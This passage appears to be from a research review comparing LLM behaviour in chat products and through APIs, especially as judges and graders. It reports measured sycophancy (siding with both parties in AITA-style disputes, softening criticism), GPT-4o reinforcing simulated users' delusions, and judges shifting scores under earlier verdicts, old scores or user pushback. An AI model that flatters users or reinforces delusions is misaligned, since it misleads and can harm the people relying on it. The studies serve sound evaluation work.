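If a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 98.0% when p is 0.99 and 90.5% when p is 0.95. Extra mistakes on easy questions therefore reduce agreement, unless the model makes the same mistakes every time. On WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking's accuracy was 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in chat. Its agreement between runs was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in chat.

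The products' rankings also differed between chat and the API. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the seven products finished in the same order in both, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The average over the nine benchmarks was 0.52. The order changed mostly on benchmarks where the products were nearly tied. The correlation was 0.11 on the academic questions of MMLU, where all the products scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. API results can thus identify a weak model fairly reliably, but they are a poor guide to which of several strong models will do best in chat.

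### Verdicts on people's conduct

AITA is the closest of the nine tasks to scoring, because the model reads an account of someone's behaviour and judges it. The name comes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote "You're the Asshole" (YTA) or "Not the Asshole" (NTA). Each pair contains a post whose author readers voted NTA and a version of the same quarrel told by the person in the wrong. A model that answers NTA to both has sided with whoever was telling the story. Wang and colleagues treat this as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and report accuracy as the percentage of pairs in which the model did not answer NTA to both.

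The table reverses the researchers' figures to show how often each model sided with both tellers. The middle column comes from a further test in which they added an approximate copy of the chat product's system prompt to the API request.

| Model | API | API with approximate chat prompt | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | not tested | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
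| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4% | not tested | 21.2% |

Six of the seven models sided with both tellers more often in chat than through the API. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about twice as often, and its 28.4-point gap is the largest in the audit. GPT 5.3 Instant did so slightly less often in chat, but the difference could be due to chance.

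These figures suggest that the models were more lenient in chat, but they don't prove it, because a judge can side with both tellers more often and still be harsher overall. Suppose one judge clears both tellers in 20 of 100 pairs and only the innocent one in the other 80. It has cleared 120 of 200 people. A second judge that clears both tellers in 40 pairs and neither in the other 60 has cleared only 80. To tell whether a model is more lenient, an evaluator would need the rate of NTA verdicts for each version of the story.

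In AITA posts, users write in the first person and ask for a verdict on their own behavior. A lecturer who pastes in a stranger's essay has much less at stake. Chat products could soften verdicts on their users without softening marks for third parties. A student who asks ChatGPT to mark their own draft is more like the AITA poster.

### Attempts to reproduce chat behaviour through the API

Wang and colleagues could not reliably recreate a chat product's behaviour by changing API settings, but their tests narrow down the possible causes of the difference between the two. If settings could recreate that behaviour, evaluators could study chat grading through the API alone.

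For five of the seven products, the researchers found publicly circulating versions of the chat system prompt and placed them before the API request. Agreement between API runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the 94.8% measured in chat, and the remaining difference could be chance. The average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring direction, barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the paper's 45 separate differences between products and benchmarks gives smaller figures, 3.8 points without the prompt and 4.2 with it, which also don't show the gap closing.

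Although the average was stable, individual results changed a lot. On AITA, the added prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its chat behaviour, but it pushed Gemini 3 Flash Fast well past its own and moved Claude Opus 4.6 away from it. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene, the prompt cut GPT 5.3 Instant's accuracy from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the chat product scored 91.3%.

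A system prompt can therefore change a model's verdicts by as much as the whole gap between chat and the API, or more. The prompts in this test were not faithful substitutes for the real ones, and the researchers note that the circulated texts may have been incomplete or out of date. Because these prompts did not close the gap, pasting in a leaked or published prompt is not a reliable way to imitate a chat product. The real hidden prompt could still be the main cause of the gap.

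The sampling test covered four models and two benchmarks, BBQ and HellaSwag. The researchers tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 and two values of top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its most likely next words. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and the largest difference between settings was 1.6 points. Changing the reasoning effort significantly affected accuracy in only one of eight tests, where GPT 5.4's accuracy on HellaSwag varied by 2.2 points.

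This makes sampling an unlikely explanation for the accuracy gap on those two benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about scores. The models answered most of these multiple-choice questions correctly and usually gave one option a much higher probability than the rest, so a little more randomness seldom changed the answer. A judge choosing between a 5 and a 6 may give them nearly equal probability, so the same randomness could change its score more often. The researchers also didn't run the sampling test on AITA, the task with the widest gap.

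They checked a few other explanations on BBQ. Accuracy did not differ significantly between three accounts with the same provider, although the ChatGPT accounts ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%. The hour and the day of the week explained almost none of the variation across the main results. The paper's main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes 200 BBQ questions accumulating in one session. This discrepancy probably matters little for BBQ, because asking each question in a fresh conversation only changed accuracy from 84.0% to 83.1% for Claude Haiku and from 93.9% to 93.7% for ChatGPT Instant.

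The remaining factors are the ones an outsider can't see, including the true system prompt and the way the provider's servers run the model. The audit can't show how much each one contributes, and neither could an evaluator who found a gap between essay scores from chat and the API.

### Social sycophancy in four chat products

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) report a much larger test with stories from the same forum. They collected 57,000 replies from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The chat replies date from 30 April to 18 May 2026. They sent each prompt once through the API with default settings and three times through chat, always in a new conversation.

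The researchers measured four behaviours. For three of them, they used 1,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, assessed whether each reply validated the poster's feelings or behaviour, softened its criticism (indirectness), or accepted the poster's description of the situation without challenge (framing). For the fourth, moral sycophancy, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of opposing stories like those in the previous audit. The model had to reply with only YTA or NTA, and they counted the pairs in which it answered NTA to both.

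The table shows the differences in percentage points. A positive number means that the behaviour was more common in chat.

| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | +0.2 | +17.5 | +29.9 | +24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +11.2 | +31.2 | +15.0 | +16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +14.9 | +21.2 | −4.5 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +1.1 | +5.6 | +1.1 | −39.3 |

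Klem and Peters report the effects mainly as odds ratios, which here are the odds of a behaviour in chat divided by its odds through the API. ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing in 92.7% of chat replies and 62.8% of API replies. The odds were about 12.7 in chat (92.7 to 7.3) and 1.7 through the API (62.8 to 37.2), which gives a ratio of about 7.5. Their statistical model puts it at 7.56. The odds ratio was 3.64 for Claude's indirectness and 3.15 for ChatGPT's moral sycophancy. For DeepSeek's moral sycophancy it was 0.16, meaning that the behaviour was less common in chat.

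Only indirectness was significantly more common in chat for all four models. A similarly indirect judge might phrase a negative assessment of an essay so gently that it is hard to recognize. That could matter a good deal to a teacher who infers a mark from the prose, but it would matter less to a script that collects only a number.

GPT-4o's assessments of the three behaviours are unreliable. In a sample of 100 replies, it found uncritical acceptance of the poster's framing in 53, while two human raters found it in 31 and 36. Overcounting alone would not create a gap between chat and API replies, since GPT-4o assessed both. But it could overcount more often in replies written in a chat product's typical style, and that would look like a difference in sycophancy. The moral measure avoids this problem because it only compares two fixed labels.

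Randomness is also a poor explanation for the results. The authors repeated the API runs at temperature 0 for the three models that allowed it, and none of the 12 comparisons gained or lost statistical significance. In chat, the three repetitions gave the same moral classification for 91.4% of the pairs.

DeepSeek is the clearest exception to the general pattern, answering NTA to both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% in chat. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese culture's greater emphasis on social harmony may have made the chat product's verdicts more consistent. But the developer's culture can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also makes the API version, which was less consistent.

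Three of the models also appeared in the audit by Wang and colleagues, which makes a rough replication possible. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are similar. Its rate of siding with both tellers rose from 23.0% through the API to 33.8% in chat in one audit, and from 22.1% to 38.3% in the other. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode also rose in both audits, by 19.0 and 9.8 points. The results for GPT 5.3 conflict. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 32.4% through the API and 29.4% in chat, while Klem and Peters found 20.4% and 44.6%.

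Both teams used the API identifier `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, and their collection periods overlapped in May 2026. Wang and colleagues had only 100 pairs, so their estimate could be off by several points, but not by enough to explain a 27-point disagreement about the gap between chat and the API. The format may have mattered, because Klem and Peters told the model to give only a verdict, while Wang and colleagues looked for one in the first 150 characters of the reply. The accounts may also have mattered, because Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise, a plan for organisations. Whatever the cause, the same model on the same kind of task can look more agreeable in chat or about equally agreeable in chat and through the API, depending on details that many evaluators would not think to report.

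On 5 May, between the two halves of Klem and Peters's data collection, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. This could easily have changed the model used in chat, but the researchers then set their software to select GPT-5.3 explicitly.

### Long conversations about delusions

The four-product study used single prompts, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined longer exchanges, in which a chatbot might gradually reinforce a user's delusions. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through ChatGPT and half through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who opened with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, signs of mania or speculative ideas. Two research assistants flagged good and bad behaviours in every reply and rated each instance from 1 to 3. The table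 gives the average total per turn.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy or overt praise | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chatbot, the reverse of the usual pattern in the sycophancy audits. With 14 conversations per cell, the 5.3-point difference in its negative behaviours is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's small difference in the other direction could easily be due to chance. Neither model shows a clear difference in sycophancy, and Klem and Peters point out that the earlier study reported no significance test for sycophancy. The research assistants also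 agreed only weakly about what counted as sycophancy.

Only the opening message was identical in chat and through the API, because Kimi K2 wrote each later message in response to the chatbot's last reply. A small early difference could have made two conversations diverge. But GPT-4o's responses in chat and through the API already differed in how much they reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation at the start, when the inputs were most alike, and this difference disappeared after about turn 15.

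Kirgis and colleagues accessed the API through OpenRouter, a forwarding service. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter after scores obtained through it differed from those obtained through the providers' own APIs. Some of GPT-4o's difference could therefore come from OpenRouter.

The researchers also compared their GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with a mid-August test of the same API name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. In August, negative behaviours outweighed positive ones roughly tenfold, but by October positive behaviours were more common. GPT-4o's API results stayed about the same. A team that compared October chat replies with August API replies would have seen much better behaviour in chat, but most of that difference would have come from the change in the API model between the two dates.

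### A moderation gap that depends on the rater

A chat product might be more cautious than an API as well as more agreeable, giving more warnings, evasions and refusals. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both chat and the API during one week in October 2025. The topics were religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and a mixed group that included violence and drugs.

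Two authors then jointly judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more filtered or restricted. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also rated the pairs as LLM judges. The table counts the pairs, out of 100 per product, in which each rater saw a difference.

| Rater | Gemini: chat more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: chat more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
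| Human authors | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that chat is consistently more restrictive. Every row leans that way, but only Claude Haiku's ratings show a large and clear effect, and they matched the human ratings on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. The human raters saw a difference in only 10 pairs for Gemini, split 6 to 4, and 4 pairs for ChatGPT, split 3 to 1. Those splits are no evidence of a direction, and GPT-4o's splits could also be chance.

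The researchers also used a fourth rater, a small classifier based on the language model DeBERTa, which they had trained to label single replies as moderated or not. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's chat replies as moderated, compared with 26% of its API replies. For Gemini, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, with 78% in chat and 89% through the API. When the researchers judged replies one at a time themselves, they found almost no difference between chat and API for either product. They rated 60% of ChatGPT's chat replies and 58% of its API replies as moderated, and 57% and 55% for Gemini.

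The raters may have been reacting to style. ChatGPT's chat replies were on average about twice as long as its API replies, while Gemini's API replies were 34% longer than its chat replies. A longer reply has more room for both information and caveats. More than half of the strongest disagreements between raters concerned replies that combined useful information with warnings, which one rater could read as moderation and another as responsible context. The study used no harmless questions as controls, so it can't show how often a rater would see moderation in ordinary replies of different lengths.

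The researchers would have reported a dramatic difference if Claude Haiku had been the only rater, but little difference if they had used only the human raters. The choice of rater could similarly affect any study that uses one LLM judge to assess another model's chat and API output. Directly comparing the numerical scores a judge gives in each setting doesn't require a second rater, because those scores are the result.

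### Answers from people's own accounts

Two smaller comparisons used real people's chat accounts, so they are closer to typical use but can't separate the effect of using chat from the effect of each user's history. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, then compared the replies with repeated API calls to the same models. Recommendations varied more in chat. For instance, when the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of API replies but 35% of chat replies. This difference in variety gives no reason to expect chat scores to be higher or lower on average.

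An appendix to *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* compares how seven models filled in Russian-language personality questionnaires in chat and through an API. The API versions described themselves as less hostile and aggressive than the chat versions. The researchers had expected the opposite because they assumed that chat products have stronger safety restrictions. The chat answers came from 15 volunteers' accounts, in products with memory. The instructions also differed slightly, with the API prompt asking for the first answer that came to mind and the chat prompt asking for an accurate one. Because of these differences, the result is weak evidence about whether using chat or an API itself changes the answers.

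### Whether either route is more agreeable or more cautious

In 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were usually more agreeable in chat than through the API. Six of the seven products in the accuracy audit sided with both tellers more often in chat, and all three providers' models in the four-product study were more sycophantic overall in chat. But DeepSeek's API version was much more likely to excuse both sides than its chat version, and GPT-4o in 2025 reinforced delusions more through the API.

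The evidence on caution is weaker. Chat replies to sensitive questions may contain more warnings, but raters disagree on the size and even the direction of the difference. In the conversations about delusions, GPT-4o referred users to help far more often in chat than through the API, while GPT-5 did so somewhat more often through the API.

A chat product can be both more agreeable and more cautious, for example reassuring a user about a quarrel but hedging its answer about religion. When it grades, agreeableness might raise the mark for a student's own personal essay, while caution might lower the score of a politically charged text or lead the judge to refuse it. Chat replies could therefore be more agreeable in general, which is compatible with the mixed directions that Scarso and colleagues found with their contested statement about human evolution.

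The best-supported prediction is that Claude Sonnet will show some extra leniency when users ask it in chat to grade their own work. Two independent audits found Sonnet 4.6 more willing to take the user's side in chat than through the API, by 11 and 16 points, and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, gave the contested statement slightly higher scores in chat. However, none of these audits tested the prediction with essays.

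## Experiments on conversation history and earlier scores

A long chat includes earlier messages that an ordinary scripted call does not, and several experiments have varied only that history. Researchers ran nearly all of them through APIs or on their own machines, where they could add a history to a request and compare the verdict with one given in a fresh context. The results therefore show how history can affect a judge, but not how much of it a particular chat product passes to the model.

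Experiments on conversation history and earlier scores are more relevant to typical use than to the choice between chat and API. Scarso and colleagues opened a new chat for every run, so earlier messages in the same chat cannot explain the gaps they found between chat and API scores. Wang and colleagues turned memory off. In ordinary use, any effect of history would be in addition to the differences they measured.

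### Yes/no verdicts after earlier verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked 12 models three kinds of yes/no question: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each kind had 21 test items, split equally between good, bad and borderline. The models judged every item in a fresh context and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers of the same kind. The earlier answers were either 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were also accurate, so a mostly-"no" history consisted mainly of plainly bad items. With ten repetitions of each condition, the experiment took 84,088 calls.

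Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points and describes it as a shift towards "no". The paper's own formula points the other way. It defines a bias score for each item as

bias score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer in a fresh context)

The target answer is "no" after a mostly-"no" or balanced history, and "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means "no" became less common. Since the analysis excludes replies that weren't a clear yes or no, "yes" must have become more common by the same amount.

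| Earlier answers | Reported bias score | Implied change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

On this reading, every type of history made the judges more lenient, because "yes" means approval in all three areas. The average increase in approvals is 8.9 points. The smaller headline figure comes from averaging the bias scores themselves:

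(−11.3 − 10.1 + 5.3) / 3 = −5.4

That calculation subtracts the approvals gained after mostly-"yes" histories from those gained after the other two types.

Two other results in the paper support the lenient reading. Temkit lists five borderline comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected in all ten fresh runs and approved in all ten runs after a mostly-"no" history. For the code questions, Temkit also recorded the probability that the model's reply would begin with "yes". For GPT-4.1 Nano, it was 0.13 in a fresh context and rose after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Temkit ran locally, it started at 0.14 and also rose every time. Temkit nonetheless writes that judges move towards the prevailing answer, and the description of the project's code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, makes the same claim. The evidence that history changes verdicts is stronger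 than the evidence that it moves them in a particular direction, but the results favour leniency.

Comparison with earlier items could produce such a shift. A rude comment may seem milder after a series of threats than it does alone, and even the balanced histories contained many plainly bad items. A further test with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B suggests that the earlier judgements matter more than the length of the conversation. On the code questions, 50 balanced verdicts reduced "no" answers by 30 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 for Llama. Fifty factual exchanges, such as naming the capital of France, reduced them by only 5 and 18 points, and the 5-point change could be due to chance. If a teacher uses a chatbot for marking, earlier messages about holiday plans will probably affect its scores less than earlier marking in the same chat.

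Conversation history had the most effect on items where a model's fresh answers were inconsistent. The mean bias score was −0.135 when the ten fresh answers were divided fairly evenly and −0.041 when all ten agreed. In grading, the equivalent would be work close to a pass mark. History changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons overall, 29.3% for code and 6.4% for meals. Temkit suggests that this difference arises because "production-ready" is a fuzzier standard than "healthy".

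A history of 50 turns had no more effect on the verdicts than one of 5. It also made no difference whether five mostly-"no" turns came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or scattered through it. Temkit did not test histories of one to four turns, so the effect may reach its full size after a single earlier verdict or may need several. Llama is a partial exception, because its probability of answering "yes" still rose between 5 and 50 turns. For most of the models, though, even a short chat history can affect the verdicts.

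Scores shifted less for larger models. The mean bias score was −0.120 for GPT-4.1 Nano versus −0.038 for GPT-5.2, and −0.077 for Claude Haiku 4.5 versus −0.041 for Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike for the other models, scores shifted slightly in the opposite direction for Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B, although the shift for Qwen3 30B was not statistically significant.

Temkit wrote these histories in advance, but in a smaller test, three models judged all 21 items of each kind in one conversation, so their own answers became the history. With the items sorted from good to bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. Temkit treats this as a sign of drift but acknowledges that the later items were worse, so a judge with no history would also have rejected more of them.

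### Fifty reports in one continuous conversation

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested letter grades on real coursework. Graduate students on a software engineering course had each written a report on a research paper. The researchers had Grok 4.1 Fast grade the first 50 submissions in three ways. In the independent mode, each report had a fresh context. In the other two modes, each request included all the reports and grades so far, as a long chat would. One of these modes went through the reports in ascending alphabetical order of file name and the other in descending order, so the order was unrelated to quality.

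The researchers ran the whole experiment through the API at temperature 0. They graded the set three times in each mode and averaged the results. They compared the modes using a form of intraclass correlation that is unaffected by uniform changes in severity. It equals 1 when two sets of grades place every report in the same relative position.

| Modes compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ascending and independent | 0.374 |
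| Descending and independent | 0.511 |
| Ascending and descending | 0.532 |

The study counts agreement below 0.5 as poor. Run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. When Grok graded the full set of 180 reports several times without history, any two runs agreed at 0.67 or better, and averages of three runs should agree more closely than single runs. The comparison is rough because one result comes from 180 reports and the other from 50.

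Conversation history also changed the general level of the grades. Both continuous modes differed significantly from independent grading, while the two orders did not differ significantly from each other. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether grades went up or down. The low agreement is more troubling for a teacher, because adding or subtracting a fixed amount could correct a uniform shift but would not restore the students' relative positions.

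The researchers also checked how many of the weakest reports, defined as those a teaching assistant had graded B or lower, landed in the bottom fifth of Grok's ranking. When Grok graded each report independently in a fresh context, 5 of the 12 weak reports (41.67%) landed there, compared with 4 (33.33%) in ascending order and 3 (25.00%) in descending order. A random ranking would place between two and three there on average. In the bottom 40%, the share was half for both independent and descending grading and a third for ascending grading. The results lean towards independent grading, but a difference of two reports is too small to be conclusive.

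Thelwall got long runs of identical scores when he entered many articles in a row into one chat. Such runs would also lower agreement with independent grading, though Zhou and colleagues found no simple pattern in how the average or spread of Grok's scores changed as the history grew.

### An old score in view

The earlier scores in a long chat usually belong to other people's work, but a student may also improve an essay and resubmit it in the same chat, with the first mark still visible. Psychologists call the influence of a previously seen number on a later judgement "anchoring". In a classic experiment, people who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at 65 gave higher estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries than people who had seen it stop at 10.

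Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight judges for a similar effect. They used 20 texts of moderate to good quality: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4.0 counted as acceptance. There were three conditions:

- In the fresh condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric.
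- In the revision condition, a note added that the text was a revision.
- In the old-score condition, the request also gave an attempt number and a previous score.

The text never changed. The researchers drew the previous score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality and always fell below the pass mark. They did not tell the judge that it was random. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations (8 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 100), of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

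The table compares the old-score condition with the fresh one. A negative number means the judge was stricter, or accepted fewer texts, when it saw an old score.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
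| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average, by more than the choice of texts could easily explain. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B.

A moderate change in score can cause a large change in outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.706 points, or 14% of the scale. Suppose it would give three texts 4.9, 4.3 and 3.5 in a fresh context, and each loses 0.7 points when an old score is in view. The first still passes with 4.2 and the third fails either way, but the second drops to 3.6 and changes from a pass to a fail. Many texts in the experiment must have been in the second text's position, because the acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's scores fell by only 0.07 points on average, but its acceptance rate still fell by 6 percentage points.

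The drop varied widely among the 20 texts, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude's average change is wide, from −1.139 to −0.245. Scores for code reviews hardly changed, with an average change of −0.047 across the judges. Scores for the other three types of text fell by between 0.28 and 0.34 points.

The experiment has two limits that matter for chat. The old-score condition added an attempt number as well as a score, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the score alone. Every old score was also a fail, so the study doesn't show whether an old score of 4.8 would raise the next one, and its results may not apply to a student whose first draft did well.

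### A response that works more like a switch

If a judge simply mixed the old score with its own assessment, an old score of 1.0 should pull the new one down much further than an old score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this by examining the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to each possible digit of its score for one piece of creative writing. In a fresh context, the digit was 5 with a probability of 0.926. With an old score in view, it was 4 with a probability of almost exactly 1, whether the old score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The researchers call this a threshold-like response, meaning that the presence of an old score changed the new one but its size hardly mattered. GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score as a sign that the text had a flaw, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

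Llama 3.2 3B showed this pattern only in part, and the two larger Llama models barely reacted. GPT-4.1's response was all-or-nothing on the first text, but it showed ordinary, gradual anchoring on another, a summary used to test remedies. There, each extra point in the old score raised the new score by 0.267 points on average, so an old score of 3.9 led to a new score about 0.77 points higher than an old score of 1.0 did. The same judge can therefore respond to old scores differently depending on the text.

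### Why a warning and step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. One told the judge to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. The other told it to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores for the one summary. The last column shows how much the new score rose for each extra point in the earlier score.

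| Prompt | Fresh context | Old score in view | Difference | Rise per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

With the warning, the judge stopped following the particular number, so an old score of 1.0 had the same effect as one of 3.9. But it still scored the summary almost half a point lower whenever an old score was present. The warning also raised scores by about a quarter of a point both with and without an old score, so the difference between the two conditions barely changed. An evaluator who had tested only the requests with old scores would have seen the average rise from 3.817 to 4.043 and concluded that the warning was working.

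Step-by-step reasoning raised the score in a fresh context but hardly changed it when the judge could see an old score, so the difference between the two conditions grew by almost half. With reasoning, the judge also followed the old score about twice as closely. This may be because a judge writing out an analysis can use the old score as a guide to how many faults to find, though the study did not examine the reasoning for this.

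These figures come from one model and one text, and the warning worked better in a second experiment. That experiment drew on a company's 441 marketing messages, which people had sorted into three categories according to whether they complied with their campaign's rules. For 219 of the messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false earlier label. Accuracy fell from 76.26% in a fresh context to 68.49% with the false label. With the warning, it was 74.43% in both conditions. With step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 68.04% to 62.56%.

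The two results are more consistent than they seem. In both, the warning stopped the judge from copying the score or label it was shown. But a failing score also suggests that the work is poor in general, and that impression could remain despite the warning. A false category label suggests little beyond the category itself, so it has little influence left once the judge ignores it.

Seeing an earlier label can also make a judge less likely to correct a mistake. An older classifier had mislabeled the other 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of them when it saw only the message, but 11.26% when it also saw the classifier's wrong answer. Teachers who ask a judge to "check this mark again" in the chat that produced it may similarly get a less independent second opinion than they expect.

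### Real histories and memory profiles

Chat histories contain much more than grading. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The chatbot was a website the researchers built on the API version of GPT 4.1 Mini, and it kept everything in a single conversation. Participants sent an average of 90 messages each.

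The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday quarrels, adapted from posts on the "Am I the Asshole" forum whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

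The models answered with no history, with a participant's whole conversation, or with a short memory profile that a model wrote from that conversation. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without history, and then the change in percentage points that the researchers estimated for each type of history using a statistical model.

| Model | No history | Whole conversation | Memory profile |
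|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, a short memory profile of the user had a much larger effect than the conversation it summarised. This may be because the request with the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. Commercial chat products build and use memories in ways that outsiders can't inspect, so the figures for this home-made profile do not carry over to them directly.

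Some models became more agreeable even when the history had nothing to do with the user. When the context contained unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophantic answers rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. This resembles Temkit's finding that Llama 3.2 3B became more approving after 50 factual exchanges.

The study measured advice rather than scores. Like the earlier audits based on the same forum, it is most relevant to students who ask a chatbot that remembers them to mark their drafts. It suggests that the amount of any extra leniency would depend heavily on the model.

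### When the user disputes the verdict

A chat user can also argue with the judge, which an ordinary scoring script never does. Researchers at Meta tested the effect of this in *Jagged Judges* (2026). Nine models judged texts for safety, toxicity, political evasiveness or signs of AI authorship, using either two labels or a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers then challenged each verdict. The scripted challenges ranged from mild doubt to a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest test, another language model argued with the judge for up to ten turns and adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

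For most ratings, the researchers counted a change only if the judge moved its rating by at least two places, for example from 4 to 2. On average across the nine judges, mild doubt changed 10% to 45% of the ratings, the invented reviewers 19% to 66%, and the adaptive opponent 62% to 91%, depending on the task. Repeating the request or trivially altering it changed only 2% to 9% of a judge's verdicts. Where the correct answer was known, changes under pressure were usually away from it.

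The researchers chose texts that judges were likely to find difficult, so a teacher who questions an ordinary essay mark should expect fewer reversals. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge when requests were repeated, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. On the first challenge, GPT-5 changed its verdict 32% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. Consistency across repeated API calls therefore doesn't show whether a judge would keep its score when challenged in a chat.

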